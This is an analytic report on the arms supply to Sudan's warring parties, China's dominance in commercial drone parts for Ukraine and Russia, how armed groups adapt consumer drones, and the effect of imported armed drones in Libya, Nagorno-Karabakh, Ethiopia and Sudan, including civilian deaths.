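The Post's documents also involved Arca Defense, the Turkish ammunition maker that has since overtaken Baykar in arms revenue. The National Interest's *Is Turkey Playing Both Sides of Sudan's Civil War?* (2025) reports that Arca had extensive contact with Algoney Hamdan Daglo Musa, the RSF's chief procurement officer and a brother of its leader, but that it is unclear whether Arca sold the RSF anything. Arca denies selling to the RSF.

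The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the article's title suggests. Messages with a procurement chief could precede either a sale or a deal that fell through. Nobody has published evidence of an Arca contract, payment or delivery like that in the Baykar case. If Arca did talk business with the RSF while Baykar was arming the RSF's enemy, Turkish officials either didn't know or didn't object, and either would reflect poorly on Turkey's export controls.

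### Chinese weapons for the Rapid Support Forces

The RSF cannot buy weapons the way a state can, but it has acquired Chinese drones, guided bombs, howitzers and air-defence systems. Most investigators think these came through the UAE, though the evidence is much stronger for some weapons than for others.

The clearest trail involves Serbian rather than Chinese munitions, because their markings named the recipient. *Sudan's Civil War Fueled by Secret Arms Shipments from UAE and Iran* (Houreld and Haroun, 2024) reports that munitions captured from the RSF had markings showing that Serbia's state arms company had made them and sent them to the UAE Armed Forces Joint Logistics Command.

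Investigators have had to work out who first bought the Chinese weapons. Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2025) examined footage of weapons that the army seized when the RSF retreated from Khartoum in March 2025 and identified an AH-4, made by China's state-owned Norinco. SIPRI's records list only one importer of the AH-4, the UAE in 2019. Another buyer may have imported it secretly, but no one has named one.

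Amnesty also identified fragments of a GB50A guided bomb, another Norinco product, from an RSF drone strike near al-Malha in North Darfur on 9 March 2025. It was the first documented use of this type of bomb in any war. Markings show it was made in 2024, so the RSF cannot have taken it from old Sudanese stocks. The bomb fits several Chinese drones, including the Wing Loong II and the FH-95. Amnesty states that in Sudan only the RSF uses these two and that the UAE provided them. Amnesty calls re-export by the UAE almost certain, which is fair for the howitzer but a little too strong for the bomb, because the evidence linking the bomb to the UAE is less direct.

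Satellite images show drones at Nyala airport in Darfur, where Yale's researchers have tracked CH-95s, which have a wingspan of 12 metres, since December 2024. Reuters identified three there in early 2025, according to Arab News' *Long-range 'kamikaze' drones seen near RSF base could worsen conflict in Sudan*, and by late April Yale counted six that were either CH-95s or the similar FH-95. An image from 6 May 2026 shows a larger aircraft, with a wingspan of 19 metres. Sudan War Monitor's *Sudan's RSF Acquires New Drones and Armored Cars* (2026) reports that Janes and Yale both identified it as a BZK-005, a surveillance and strike drone with a range of about 2,400 km.

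The BZK-005 is harder to connect to the UAE than the howitzer because the UAE is not among its known operators, which are China, Mauritania and Indonesia. Yale cites the drone's appearance at Abu Dhabi arms shows in 2022 and 2024, joint ventures between its maker and Emirati firms, and earlier transfers to the RSF that investigators have linked to Edge and International Golden Group. These facts make the UAE the most likely route but do not rule out others.

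### Flights, crews and supply lines

The Sudan Conflict Observatory, a monitoring group, identified 32 flights between June 2023 and May 2024 that it concluded with "near certainty" had carried weapons from the UAE to the RSF. According to Middle East Eye, a confidential paper by five UN experts in November 2024 also described multiple flights from the UAE to bases in Chad from which smugglers supply the RSF. Flight data don't record an aircraft's cargo, so the evidence that these flights carried weapons comes from their destinations and from what was later found in Sudan.

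The Pentagon's intelligence arm and the State Department's intelligence bureau reported in 2025 that the UAE was sending more Chinese drones and other weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Middle East Eye. Outsiders cannot check that intelligence.

The broadest findings come from the UN fact-finding mission, which reported on 3 September 2026. Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026) describes a supply network that connected people and companies in the UAE, Chad, south-eastern Libya and Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia. Il-76 cargo aircraft used Bosaso in Puntland and three Libyan towns as hubs, and the goods entered Sudan through Chad or Nyala airport. The mission matched AH-4s, Chinese FK-2000 air-defence systems and other equipment in RSF-held areas to earlier exports to the UAE.

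The network also supplied people, which a force needs if it is to use large drones. The mission estimated that recruiters found the RSF up to 2,000 Colombian contractors, who operated and maintained drones, artillery and air defences. Witnesses described two months of training at a military-style site at Ghayathi in the UAE. The mission's chair, Mohamed Chande Othman, told the Human Rights Council that the Colombians also trained others, according to UN Geneva's *HRC63* (2026). In April 2026 a Security Council committee put sanctions on Álvaro Quijano, a retired Colombian colonel based in Abu Dhabi, for running the recruitment.

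The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the network existed, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan* (Mcneil, 2026) quotes the mission as referring to people and entities "operating from, registered in, or linked to" the UAE, whereas Amnesty accuses the Emirati state directly.

### What the UAE and China answer

The UAE denies these allegations. According to the China-Global South Project's *UAE Denies Supplying Chinese Weapons to Sudan Paramilitaries* (2025), Salem Aljaberi, a senior foreign ministry official, called Amnesty's claims baseless. He argued that the howitzer had been on the international market for nearly a decade, so it was wrong to assume that only one country had bought it. He is right that the UAE's status as the only known buyer does not prove that it supplied the howitzer, but his argument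 does not apply to the Serbian munitions, which were marked with the Emirati forces as the recipient.

In September 2026 the UAE repeated that it had provided no arms to any party since Sudan's war began. *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, reports that the UAE told the UN mission it had investigated entities under its jurisdiction and found nothing linking them to mercenary activity. In November the UAE responded to another UN account of its role with what PassBlue's *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War Is Met With* (2026) calls "a long denial".

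The UAE also supports extending the UN arms embargo from Darfur to the whole of Sudan. Its support may be sincere, but the extension would affect the army's suppliers most, because they deliver to Port Sudan, which is outside the current embargo. Nyala, where the Chinese drones arrive, is already covered.

In May 2025 Khalid Aleisir, the Sudanese government's spokesman, asked China to intervene with the UAE, arguing that the UAE had broken the end-user certificates in its contracts by passing Chinese drones to the RSF. He also asked China to disable the technology that operates the drones, according to Sudan Tribune. China is not known to have publicly answered either request. Norinco had not replied to Amnesty's April 2025 letter when Amnesty published its findings.

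Massoud (2026) reports in *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur* that China and Russia want the Security Council's sanctions confined to Darfur. The existing embargo already forbids supplying the RSF, so their position does not amount to defending the group's supplies. But the embargo depends on governments to enforce it, and China is both a permanent member of the Council and the country where the drones were made. After Sudan's complaint, the US agencies reported more Chinese drones and the BZK-005 arrived. If Beijing did raise the matter privately, it had little visible effect.

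### Where a licence check could have caught them

A licensing officer can stop a transfer only at certain points, and needs different information at each.

| Transfer | Who could have stopped it | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| TB2s to Sudan's army | Turkey, in the nine months between the contract and the first flight | The buyer's name, which was in the contract |
| Brass cups to Giad Elsewedy Cables | India, before shipment | That Sudan's army had a stake in a cable company |
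| AH-4 howitzers to the RSF | The UAE, on departure; China, by inspecting them after the 2019 sale | Whether the UAE still had all the howitzers it bought |
| GB50A bombs to the RSF | China, in or after 2024 | The buyer's record of passing weapons on |
| BZK-005 to the RSF | China, before export | The first buyer, who is still publicly unknown |
| Blowfish parts or support, if they leave the UAE | The UAE | Where AxisNova's customers are |

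The buyer was easiest to check in Turkey's case. An officer who had the contract could have learned online within minutes that Defense Industries System was under US sanctions. However, Turkey does not have to apply US sanctions, and Port Sudan lies outside the UN embargo, so the sale could have passed a check based only on Turkish and UN rules. State-controlled Roketsan makes missiles for Baykar's drones, and 600 warheads had to leave the country by air, so it is hard to believe that the state knew nothing. Most likely, officials either approved the sale or chose not to look into it.

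The howitzers were harder for China to stop than the bomb. No officer in 2019 could have foreseen a war that began in 2023, although Amnesty has also published evidence that the UAE had supplied Chinese Wing Loongs in Libya. A later inspection, with Chinese officials visiting Emirati depots to count the howitzers, would have helped. Beijing had more warning about the bomb, because by 2024 there were public allegations about the UAE's role in both Libya and Sudan. Norinco presumably knows who bought that batch and could settle much of the dispute by naming the buyer.

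Turkey may be able to run a similar test on Ayin's report that an Akıncı has reached the RSF through Emirati networks. If true, both sides of the war would have the same Turkish drone model. Ayin does not link the claim to a particular aircraft, so it is only a lead. The UAE is one of Baykar's Akıncı customers. If its drones carry the GPS trackers that Turkish officials describe, Ankara can check whether any of them has left its approved location.

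Licensing has little effect once weapons are on their way to Darfur. Chad denies that its facilities served the RSF's supply lines, but the mission concluded that private networks crossed Chad's remote border areas. Libya and Somalia gave the mission no substantive answers. Armed groups loyal to Khalifa Haftar's forces control the routes in south-eastern Libya, and the mission found that these groups were backing the convoys.

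## Commercial drones and parts as a route to AI weapons

An army or armed group can also build an AI-enabled weapon from commercial goods. It can buy camera drones, motors, batteries and small computers, assemble them and add an explosive. Most of these goods come from China, whose factories supply both sides of the war in Ukraine.

### How civilian goods become weapons

A camera drone is useful in war without any changes. It hovers by itself while its operator watches the video and tells an artillery crew where the shells are landing. Ukrainian soldiers flew thousands of DJI Mavics near Kyiv in 2022, according to Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a study for RUSI. That year a Mavic with a thermal camera cost about $5,000. An American military quadcopter with the same thermal resolution and flight time, the Teal Golden Eagle, cost $14,800, though it was sturdier and had an encrypted link.

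An FPV drone consists mostly of hobby parts, and only the explosive is military. Drone racers buy the same frames, motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers (the circuit boards that turn a pilot's commands into motor speeds). In October 2022 the Russian arms maker Almaz-Antey announced an FPV drone that many observers took for a Chinese racing model with extra waterproofing. Its control unit still carried the Chinese manufacturer's brand. Heavier bomber drones on both sides use motors that a Shenzhen firm made for crop-spraying in wet weather.

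To make such a drone AI-enabled, a workshop adds a small computer that runs detection or tracking software on the camera's video and sends steering commands to the flight controller. Robot makers and hobbyists use similar computers. Observers have seen one of the cheapest, the Chinese Orange Pi, on Russian FPV drones, and the V2U carries an Nvidia module. Some commercial drones come with detection or tracking built in. The Chinese maker Autel advertises AI target recognition on its EVO Max 4T, which Russia has tried to produce at home since 2023.

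The World Economic Forum (2022) warned that free AI software and low-power processors would let people turn camera drones into "home-made" autonomous weapons. Part of that warning has come true in the war in Ukraine, where cheap guidance modules are now common, but drones that choose their own targets remain rare.

None of these purchases needs an arms contract, because every item has a civilian use. Users assemble the parts into weapons in their own workshops, after the last customs check. The sales usually involve no end-user certificate, and the seller may be a web shop that doesn't know its customer. China now requires licences for many drone parts, but a customs officer still can't tell by inspecting a crate of small motors whether they will power racing drones or attack drones.

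### DJI's place in the market

DJI's Mavics had 76 per cent of the world drone market in March 2021, according to *Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 study by the Ukrainian research centre Snake Island Institute and the country's defence manufacturers' association. The study also estimates that China makes around 75 per cent of the world's drones. Tollast cites a 2024 estimate that China supplies about 80 per cent of the market for multirotor drones, including parts. The DJI figure is old, and the others measure different things, but all three suggest that Chinese firms supply at least three drones in four.

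Ukraine depended on China even more heavily at the start of the war. In 2022 it imported about 530,000 drones, 97 per cent of them from China, and made only 3,000 to 5,000 itself. About 96 per cent of that year's drones were therefore Chinese. The Snake Island Institute concludes that as many as 99 per cent were, but that is the share Ukraine imported from all countries.

In October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said his country was buying 60 per cent of DJI's output. The Snake Island Institute applies the figure to Mavic drones alone, which is more plausible because DJI also makes other products, such as farm drones. The figure is a politician's estimate, not company data.

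Ukrainian firms have since taken over assembly. By 2024, 95 per cent of the drones the defence ministry supplied came from Ukrainian workshops. But Ukraine's imports of drone parts rose from $7.7 million in 2022 to $135.5 million in 2024, and nearly nine-tenths by value of the parts it bought in early 2024 came from China.

### Chinese shares, part by part

Tollast interviewed 18 drone designers, manufacturers and users between May and October 2025, but had no access to commercially sensitive production data. The Snake Island Institute questioned 30 Ukrainian manufacturers, held longer interviews with 13 manufacturers and other insiders, and used customs records up to June 2025. Its sample is small, and the association that helped with the study would benefit from the Western investment the study recommends. The two studies agree on which parts are hardest to replace.

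| Part | China's position | What Ukraine makes | Cost of avoiding China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and magnets | About 90% of neodymium; over 80% of neodymium magnets | Motors, with imported magnets | Up to ten times as much for magnets |
| Batteries | Dominant in small, high-power packs | Packs, from imported cells | Little, at $90–130 a pack |
| Flight controllers | SpeedyBee dominant until recently; only source of a common display chip | Boards, with many imported chips | $180 or more against $70, including speed controller |
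| Ordinary cameras | Main supplier early in the war | Some, from Japanese parts | Several times the price |
| Thermal cameras | About 90% of those sold in Ukraine; over 80% of germanium | Cameras from at least four firms, mostly with Chinese lenses and sensors | Higher with American lenses |

Batteries are the easiest Chinese drone parts to replace because Samsung, LG and Panasonic make cells on a huge scale outside China. Ukrainian firms build packs with cells from Samsung or the Taiwanese maker Molicel. Even so, the American drone maker Skydio had to ration batteries after China suddenly cut off its supply in late 2024.

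Magnets are the hardest drone parts to make locally. Drone motors need strong, light neodymium-iron-boron magnets, and the cheap alternative, ferrite, is too weak. In 2025 the Ukrainian firm Motor-G was making nearly 100,000 motors a month with imported magnets. Ukraine's target of 400,000 drones a month would take about 1.6 million motors, so the factory could equip about one drone in 16. Ukrainian tax law also discourages local production because it exempts finished drone parts from VAT but taxes the magnets and other inputs that a motor factory needs.

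Drones need only a small amount of this material. Tollast and the drone expert Michael Dewhirst estimate that all the drones Ukraine and NATO have announced could require 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. That is about 0.2 per cent of the 300,000 tonnes China made in 2024, but almost 30 per cent of the 2,000 tonnes Europe expected to make in 2025. Carmakers get priority for Europe's magnets, so drone firms that want non-Chinese ones must compete with much larger customers.

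Ukrainian firms can design flight controller boards and buy the main processor from STMicroelectronics, a European company, but they depend on China for cheap minor components, such as the chip that overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video. STMicroelectronics is also expanding production in China to keep its costs down. In a US government survey, 44 per cent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries, so a "China-free" label is hard to verify.

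Some of the published price gaps between Chinese and non-Chinese parts look too wide. The Snake Island Institute compares a Chinese power transistor bought in bulk for $0.20–0.30 with a Western one bought at retail for $1–1.50. Its own average, which puts non-Chinese electronic parts at two to four times the Chinese price, is probably a better guide. The tenfold figure comes from three of Tollast's interviewees and applies only to certain parts. A Taiwanese research institute also gives ten times as the upper limit for video transmission chips.

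### How far the replacement has gone

China's share of Ukraine's drone-part imports, by value, fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025. Most of the rest came from the European Union. Ukraine has replaced fewer Chinese parts than these customs figures suggest. Its firms also buy Chinese parts through Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and customs records may count some of these as Polish or Emirati. In a survey of 30 manufacturers, 29 still imported parts from China. The chief executive of the drone maker Vyriy says that buying through a third country adds only 1 or 2 per cent to the price, though it takes longer.

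The United States has gone furthest in excluding Chinese parts. Its armed forces keep a list of approved drones without certain Chinese components, including flight controllers, radios and cameras. But as of July 2025, three leading American makers could together produce only about 48,000 small drones a year, roughly what Ukraine uses in a week. The US Army's 2026 budget request includes packs of six FPV drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846 per pack. This works out to about $5,800 per drone, at least ten times what a Ukrainian unit pays, though Ukrainian prices often leave out the goggles, controller and labour.

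European governments have mostly started with purchasing rules and partnerships. Lithuania banned Chinese drones in 2024, and Poland has become the top importer of Taiwanese ones. Britain took delivery of just 3,000 FPV drones in August 2025. Small orders keep prices high, because factories make motors more cheaply and reliably when they produce tens of thousands of identical ones.

China is less dominant in the computers that run the AI. The chipmaker Nvidia is American. Auterion, also American, makes controllers with AI guidance in Texas and Kyiv, and planned to send Ukraine 33,000 AI kits in 2025. China therefore dominates the drone market mostly through cheap airframes, motors and sensors, while the strongest processors come from companies that the United States can regulate.

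### Chinese parts in Russian and Iranian drones

China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million in the first half of 2024, 72 times as much as those to Ukraine, Tollast reports. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Ukraine was buying many of its Chinese drones through third countries. But other evidence suggests that Russia has better access. In 2023 and 2024, 97 Chinese suppliers reportedly exported at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers. Some Ukrainian manufacturers have heard that Chinese factories fill large Russian orders before theirs.

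Russian buyers have also bought a Chinese motor plant and production lines, according to Ukrainian executives, who have reason to stress the competition they face. Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones, was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the plant. In another case, a Chinese supplier told Vyriy that the company could have motors almost immediately, because a large Russian customer had bought the production lines to move them to Russia.

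The best-documented recent shipment is 46 tonnes of polyacrylonitrile, the polymer used to make carbon fibre, which the Chinese state-owned company Jilin Chemical Fiber Group supplied to the Russian plant Alabuga-Volokno. Politico and The Telegraph published an investigation of the shipment in September 2026, based on Russian transport and customs documents. The Insider's *Chinese state company secretly supplied Russia’s Rosatom with raw materials* (2026) also describes it. Alabuga-Volokno belongs to the Russian state nuclear group Rosatom, has been under Western sanctions since 2023, and makes carbon fibre for Geran drones. David Albright, a weapons expert in Washington, estimated that 46 tonnes would be enough for about 1,300 Gerans.

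The paperwork, dated 2026, gave a customs code for civilian synthetic fibres such as nylon. Albright says the correct code would have marked the cargo as dual-use. A wrong code could be a mistake, but Kerri Bitsoff, a former US Treasury official, thinks it could also have been meant to hide what was shipped. A Ukrainian research group obtained the documents, and the US House committee on China judged them authentic. Britain's foreign ministry did not dispute them, according to Meduza's *China secretly supplied 46 tons of drone-production materials to Russia* (2026).

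Meduza also repeats Politico's claim that this was the first confirmed evidence of direct material supplies from China. The claim seems too strong, since the Snake Island Institute had already listed carbon-fibre yarns among China's exports to sanctioned Russian firms. The Ukrainian group has counted at least eight tenders since 2022 for shipments from Jilin to the same plant.

Leaked Rosatom documents describe a carbon-fibre plant that could supply enough for 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78 per cent by 2029, according to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026). If both figures describe the same increase, Russia now makes about 36,000 a year, and one 46-tonne shipment would last less than two weeks. The repeated tenders therefore matter more than the single shipment.

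China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a smear, saying that China had not given "lethal weapons" to Russia or Ukraine and tightly controlled dual-use exports. The claim about weapons may be literally true of this cargo, since polyacrylonitrile is not a weapon. The documents suggest that a state-owned company sent a controlled material to a sanctioned plant under a civilian code, which would cast doubt on the claim about export controls. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, argues that the authorities must have known about supplies on this scale. But 46 tonnes is only a few container loads, so state ownership and the series of tenders are better grounds for suspicion than the quantity. Rosatom says it complies with the law.

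Chinese companies supply electronics and engines that end up in Iranian and Russian drones and missiles, according to weapons experts cited in *Chinese dual-use electronics are helping Iran and Russia build deadlier drones* (Bellini, 2026). In September 2026 the United States sanctioned ten people and entities for procuring weapons and components for Iran's defence ministry. US officials said the recipients included HESA, the state company that makes the Shahed drone (The Insider, *U.S. levies sanctions on suppliers to Iran's defense industry*, 2026). Chinese engines have also reached Russian drone makers mislabelled as "cooling units", according to a 2025 Reuters investigation cited by the Snake Island Institute.

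### Why software spreads more easily

A detection model is a file of numbers that a program has learned from labelled pictures. Anyone can download a general one for free, including YOLOv5, which the V2U reportedly uses. Models are harder to control than physical parts such as motors, which can run out, rise in price, be refused to a customer or be inspected at customs. Developers can copy a model to one another in minutes, and its creator can't withhold spare parts from a user who turns it into a weapon.

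General image-recognition models recognise everyday things, such as people and cars. A developer has to train one further on labelled images to make it recognise a particular kind of military vehicle. The war in Ukraine produces a lot of footage of such vehicles, because camera and FPV drones send back video and soldiers post much of it online. Many armies in Africa and Asia use the same Soviet-designed vehicles as Russia and Ukraine, so a model trained on this footage could have some use there.

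CSIS found that a copied model goes out of date unless developers keep retraining it. An army flying thousands of drones can collect new footage for retraining every day, which someone with an old copy can't do.

Software that a manufacturer controls spreads less freely than open software. DJI's drones run on closed software that the company can update remotely, and in March 2022 users complained of an update that prevented them from reversing later updates. DJI's AeroScope tool could also locate a drone's operator. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers responded by altering the drones' software, about 40 times in two years by one account. DJI's control slowed the soldiers but didn't stop them, and the developers of an open model have no such control.

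Small firms also sell the software already installed, so buyers don't have to write their own. Hosford notes that Chinese exhibitions mix civilian drone products with openly military ones, such as target-recognition modules and stealth coatings, and that the two can be hard to tell apart. Paterson and Khalil (2026) write in *The ungoverned sky*, a paper for Australia's Lowy Institute, that 3D printing and free design files also make drones easier to modify.

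### What armed groups have obtained

Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters when it held territory in Iraq and Syria (Goxho, 2026). More than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups still take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), but the best recent data come from the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026.

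The drone campaign began with homemade bombs dropped from quadcopters. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, carried out the first documented attack, on a militia camp in Mali, and has since struck in several countries. Lawfare reports that its fleet includes FPV drones and DJI models such as the Matrice and the Mavic 2. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group in northern Mali, began using drones about ten months later and advanced faster. In February 2025 it attacked an airport with a FlyDragon, a Chinese surveillance drone that can carry up to 10 kg, which the group had modified for strikes. By July it had fibre-optic drones, which jammers can't stop.

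In September 2025 an FLA FPV drone hit a control centre for Mali's Turkish TB2s. FPV drones struck a TB2 ground station again in April 2026, when the FLA and JNIM attacked the city of Kidal together. Mali had bought the expensive TB2s through an arms contract, but its opponents could attack the aircraft's crews and ground equipment with drones built from consumer parts.

The closest any of these groups has come to a swarm attack was on 11 March 2026, when the FLA launched about 25 drones in two waves at a camp in Gao. A Russian air-defence system stopped most of the first wave but failed against the second. News reports called the attack a swarm, but Lyammouri and Milnes point out that it doesn't meet stricter definitions, which require the drones to act autonomously and communicate in flight.

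FLA footage shows operators "adjusting the lock" on a target after a first hit. "Lock" may refer to tracking software, which many consumer drones have for filming moving people, or to the pilot's aim. Lyammouri and Milnes treat the adjustment as a sign of skilled flying, and it is weak evidence of AI.

### What still holds them back

Lyammouri and Milnes conclude from their modelling that a shortage of drones probably limits these groups more than a lack of ability does. JNIM's choices support this. It makes the most attacks but has shown no new ability in over a year, and it increasingly drops bombs from reusable drones, which saves its stock. A group that must save drones for attacks also has few to spare for tests. Modelling can't settle the matter, though, because nobody outside the groups knows how many drones they have.

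Other accounts put more weight on people's skills. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* lists members' technical know-how alongside outside support and control of transport routes. *Drone terror rising* (2026), from the US military's Africa magazine ADF, reports that an FLA colonel moved to JNIM in mid-2024 and was later connected to a JNIM drone attack that killed 41 Malian soldiers. Goxho writes that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters. Skills spread through such moves and training, and Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the share of attacks by operators with only basic ability fell from 71 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025.

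However, these are mostly flying skills. Retraining a detection model takes labelled footage of local vehicles and people who understand the software, and each failed test can mean losing a drone. This was hard even for Ukraine's large industry. Tollast attributes the small share of AI drones at the front in 2025 to the complexity of training computer vision.

The groups also have little need for AI guidance so far, because it mainly protects against jamming, and defenders in the Sahel used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents. If governments there buy jammers, the groups will have a reason to adopt drones that resist jamming. Lyammouri and Milnes expect them to turn first to fibre-optic drones, because in their simulation an integrated defence stops about 90 per cent of ordinary drones but only 51 per cent of fibre-optic ones.

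A group that wanted AI guidance could avoid much of the data and software work by buying a finished module like those sold in Ukraine. It would still need a pilot to find each target and enough drones to learn what the module can do.

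## What exported drones have done in wars

In four wars since 2019, at least one side has fought with imported armed drones, and in each war the front line moved after the drones arrived. The timing alone doesn't prove that the drones caused the shift, because foreign crews, jammers or fresh ground troops usually arrived at about the same time.

| War | Armed drones on one side | Armed drones on the other |
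|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2019–20 | Tripoli government: Turkish TB2s | Khalifa Haftar's forces: Chinese Wing Loong IIs, supplied by the UAE |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Azerbaijan: Turkish TB2s, Israeli loitering munitions | Armenian forces: no comparable fleet |
| Ethiopia, 2021–22 | Federal army: drones from the UAE, Iran, Turkey and China | Tigrayan forces: none |
| Sudan, since 2024 | Army: Turkish TB2s and Akıncıs, Iranian Mohajers and Ababils | Rapid Support Forces (RSF): Chinese drones, mostly through the UAE; Serbian and FPV drones |

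### Libya

Haftar, whose forces controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli in April 2019. The Tripoli government had its first TB2s within weeks, but they did not break the siege that year. The Wing Loongs supporting Haftar could fly farther than the TB2s and hit the airfields they used, while Russian mercenaries reinforced his troops on the ground.

Around the turn of the year Turkey greatly increased its support, sending more TB2s, Turkish pilots, air defences, jammers and Syrian fighters. By June 2020 Haftar's forces had retreated from the capital. Allen (2025), in *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*, a study for the US Defense Department's Africa Center for Strategic Studies, calls the TB2 decisive in that defeat, but also credits the air defences and jamming gear that let government forces attack by ground and air together.

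The stalemate of 2019 is the best evidence that the TB2s could not have won alone, since the same model had already failed against Haftar's forces. The comparison is imperfect because Turkey also sent more of them later. The advance stopped at the approaches to eastern Libya, where Haftar still had his own drones and the backing of Russia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked to recover Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region that ethnic Armenian forces had held since the 1990s, and won in about six weeks. Its Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli loitering munitions destroyed many tanks, artillery pieces and air-defence vehicles.

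Armenia's air defence was weak, and much of it dated from Soviet times. Azerbaijan flew old crop-dusting biplanes over the front so that Armenian crews would fire at them and give away their positions. Azerbaijan was also richer, with a defence budget more than three times Armenia's. Its infantry made the decisive advance in early November, climbing through wooded mountains to take the town of Shusha in fog that limited the drones' view. Armenia accused Turkish officers of helping to direct the offensive, and Turkey denied taking part in the fighting.

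Drones explain well how fast the Armenian side lost its armour and air defences, but they explain less well why Azerbaijan won, because it started with more money and more modern weapons. Armenia seems to have decided that it wants such drones too, since it has now paraded a Chinese CH-4.

### Ethiopia

In late 2021 Tigrayan forces from northern Ethiopia advanced to within 200 km of the capital, Addis Ababa. They had no drones and little air defence, and they were far from their own supplies. The federal army attacked them with its new drones as they moved, and by the end of the year they had withdrawn to Tigray.

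Allen names Ethiopia, Libya and Sudan as the wars in which MALE drones triggered decisive shifts in territory. In Ethiopia, however, the government also called up large numbers of recruits, and militias from the Amhara and Afar regions fought beside them. Eritrean troops joined the 2022 offensive, in which the army surrounded Tigray's capital, Mekelle. That offensive ended in a ceasefire in November. The drones therefore explain the Tigrayan retreat of 2021 better than they explain the end of the war almost a year later. In Amhara, where the army's former militia allies began a guerrilla war in 2023, the same drones did not cause a comparable retreat.

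### Sudan

Sudan's army has used drones and crewed aircraft since the war began in April 2023, and until early 2025 it carried out more than 90 per cent of the recorded drone strikes. Allen considers its Turkish and Iranian drones crucial to the offensives that drove the RSF out of populated areas in and around Khartoum. The timing is consistent with this, as the first TB2s under Baykar's contract arrived in August 2024 and the army began its offensive in the capital the following month. But the army also needed infantry to clear a city of that size, militias fought alongside it, and an RSF commander, Abu Aqla Keikal, defected to the army with his men in October.

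The RSF soon had its own drone fleet, and in September 2024 it began mass drone attacks on El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur. It captured the city in October 2025. Within a year, the army had retaken the capital but lost Darfur. Allen describes this as a general problem with proxy wars, in which a foreign backer can match whatever the other side's backer has sent, keeping both sides fighting and preventing either from winning.

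### Do drones favour the weak?

Some see drones as an equaliser because they give an air force to those who could never afford one. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2021, after the wars in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, that drones would undermine existing land forces and had helped make Turkey a regional power. In a policy brief on African wars, Kurtz, Lacher and Tull note that cheap but advanced combat drones let forces with little air power carry out precision strikes. They name the UAE, Turkey and Iran as the main drivers of the spread since 2019. China built many of the aircraft but is not on that list, presumably because some of its drones reached African wars through the UAE.

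Antonio Calcara and colleagues made the sceptics' most developed case in a 2022 article in *International Security*. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and needed support from other forces to be effective. They argue that the advantage goes to whichever side is better at hiding its own forces and finding the enemy's. This takes training and many kinds of equipment, so a poor army can't gain the advantage just by buying a few drones.

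The two camps disagree mainly about what to compare the results with. Both accept that TB2s destroyed a great deal of equipment. The four wars offer little support for calling drones an "equaliser", if that means they let a weaker side beat a stronger one. Azerbaijan was the stronger side, and Ethiopia's government was fighting a rebel region that had no drones. In Sudan both sides had foreign suppliers. Only the government in Tripoli was clearly losing before the drones came, and it won after Turkey had joined the war on its behalf.

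These four are also the wars in which drones appeared to matter most, so they make drones look more effective than they usually are. Drones have a poorer record against guerrillas. American and, more recently, Turkish strikes in Somalia have helped the government retake territory from al-Shabaab and Islamic State. But the militants responded by spreading out and regrouping where aircraft can't easily watch them, and the government had too few troops to hold what it took. A commentary by West Point's Modern War Institute concludes that drones have not dramatically shifted the balance for African militaries, and Brendon Cannon, a specialist in international security, argues in allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* that they rarely deliver victory.

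Buyers have kept acquiring armed drones despite disappointing results. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that non-democracies have become more likely to acquire them, especially as China and Turkey have grown as suppliers. This finding fits the earlier account of Beijing and Ankara selling to governments that Washington had refused, though it does not measure success in war. Poland and Croatia, both democracies, have also ordered Turkish TB2s.

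Most buyers rarely use their drones in combat. At least 31 African countries have acquired military drones, but six of them (Sudan, Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, Mali, Libya and Somalia) account for 93 per cent of the recorded drone strikes that Allen found.

### Civilian deaths

The UN Human Rights Office confirmed that drone strikes killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026. Bernacchi (2026) calculates in *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan* that this is about 73 per cent of the more than 2,230 civilian deaths the office confirmed in the war in that period. The office counts only deaths it can confirm and believes the true toll is probably higher.

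The number of civilians killed by drones in Sudan varied from month to month. At least 1,390 civilians died from January to June, and drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the casualties, according to the office's announcement, carried in allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026). That is roughly 185 drone deaths a month. Drones killed close to 520 more civilians from July to October, or 130 a month. But the office had documented 306 deaths from drone strikes in the first three weeks of October alone, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026). If all of those were civilians, drones killed no more than about 70 a month from July to September.

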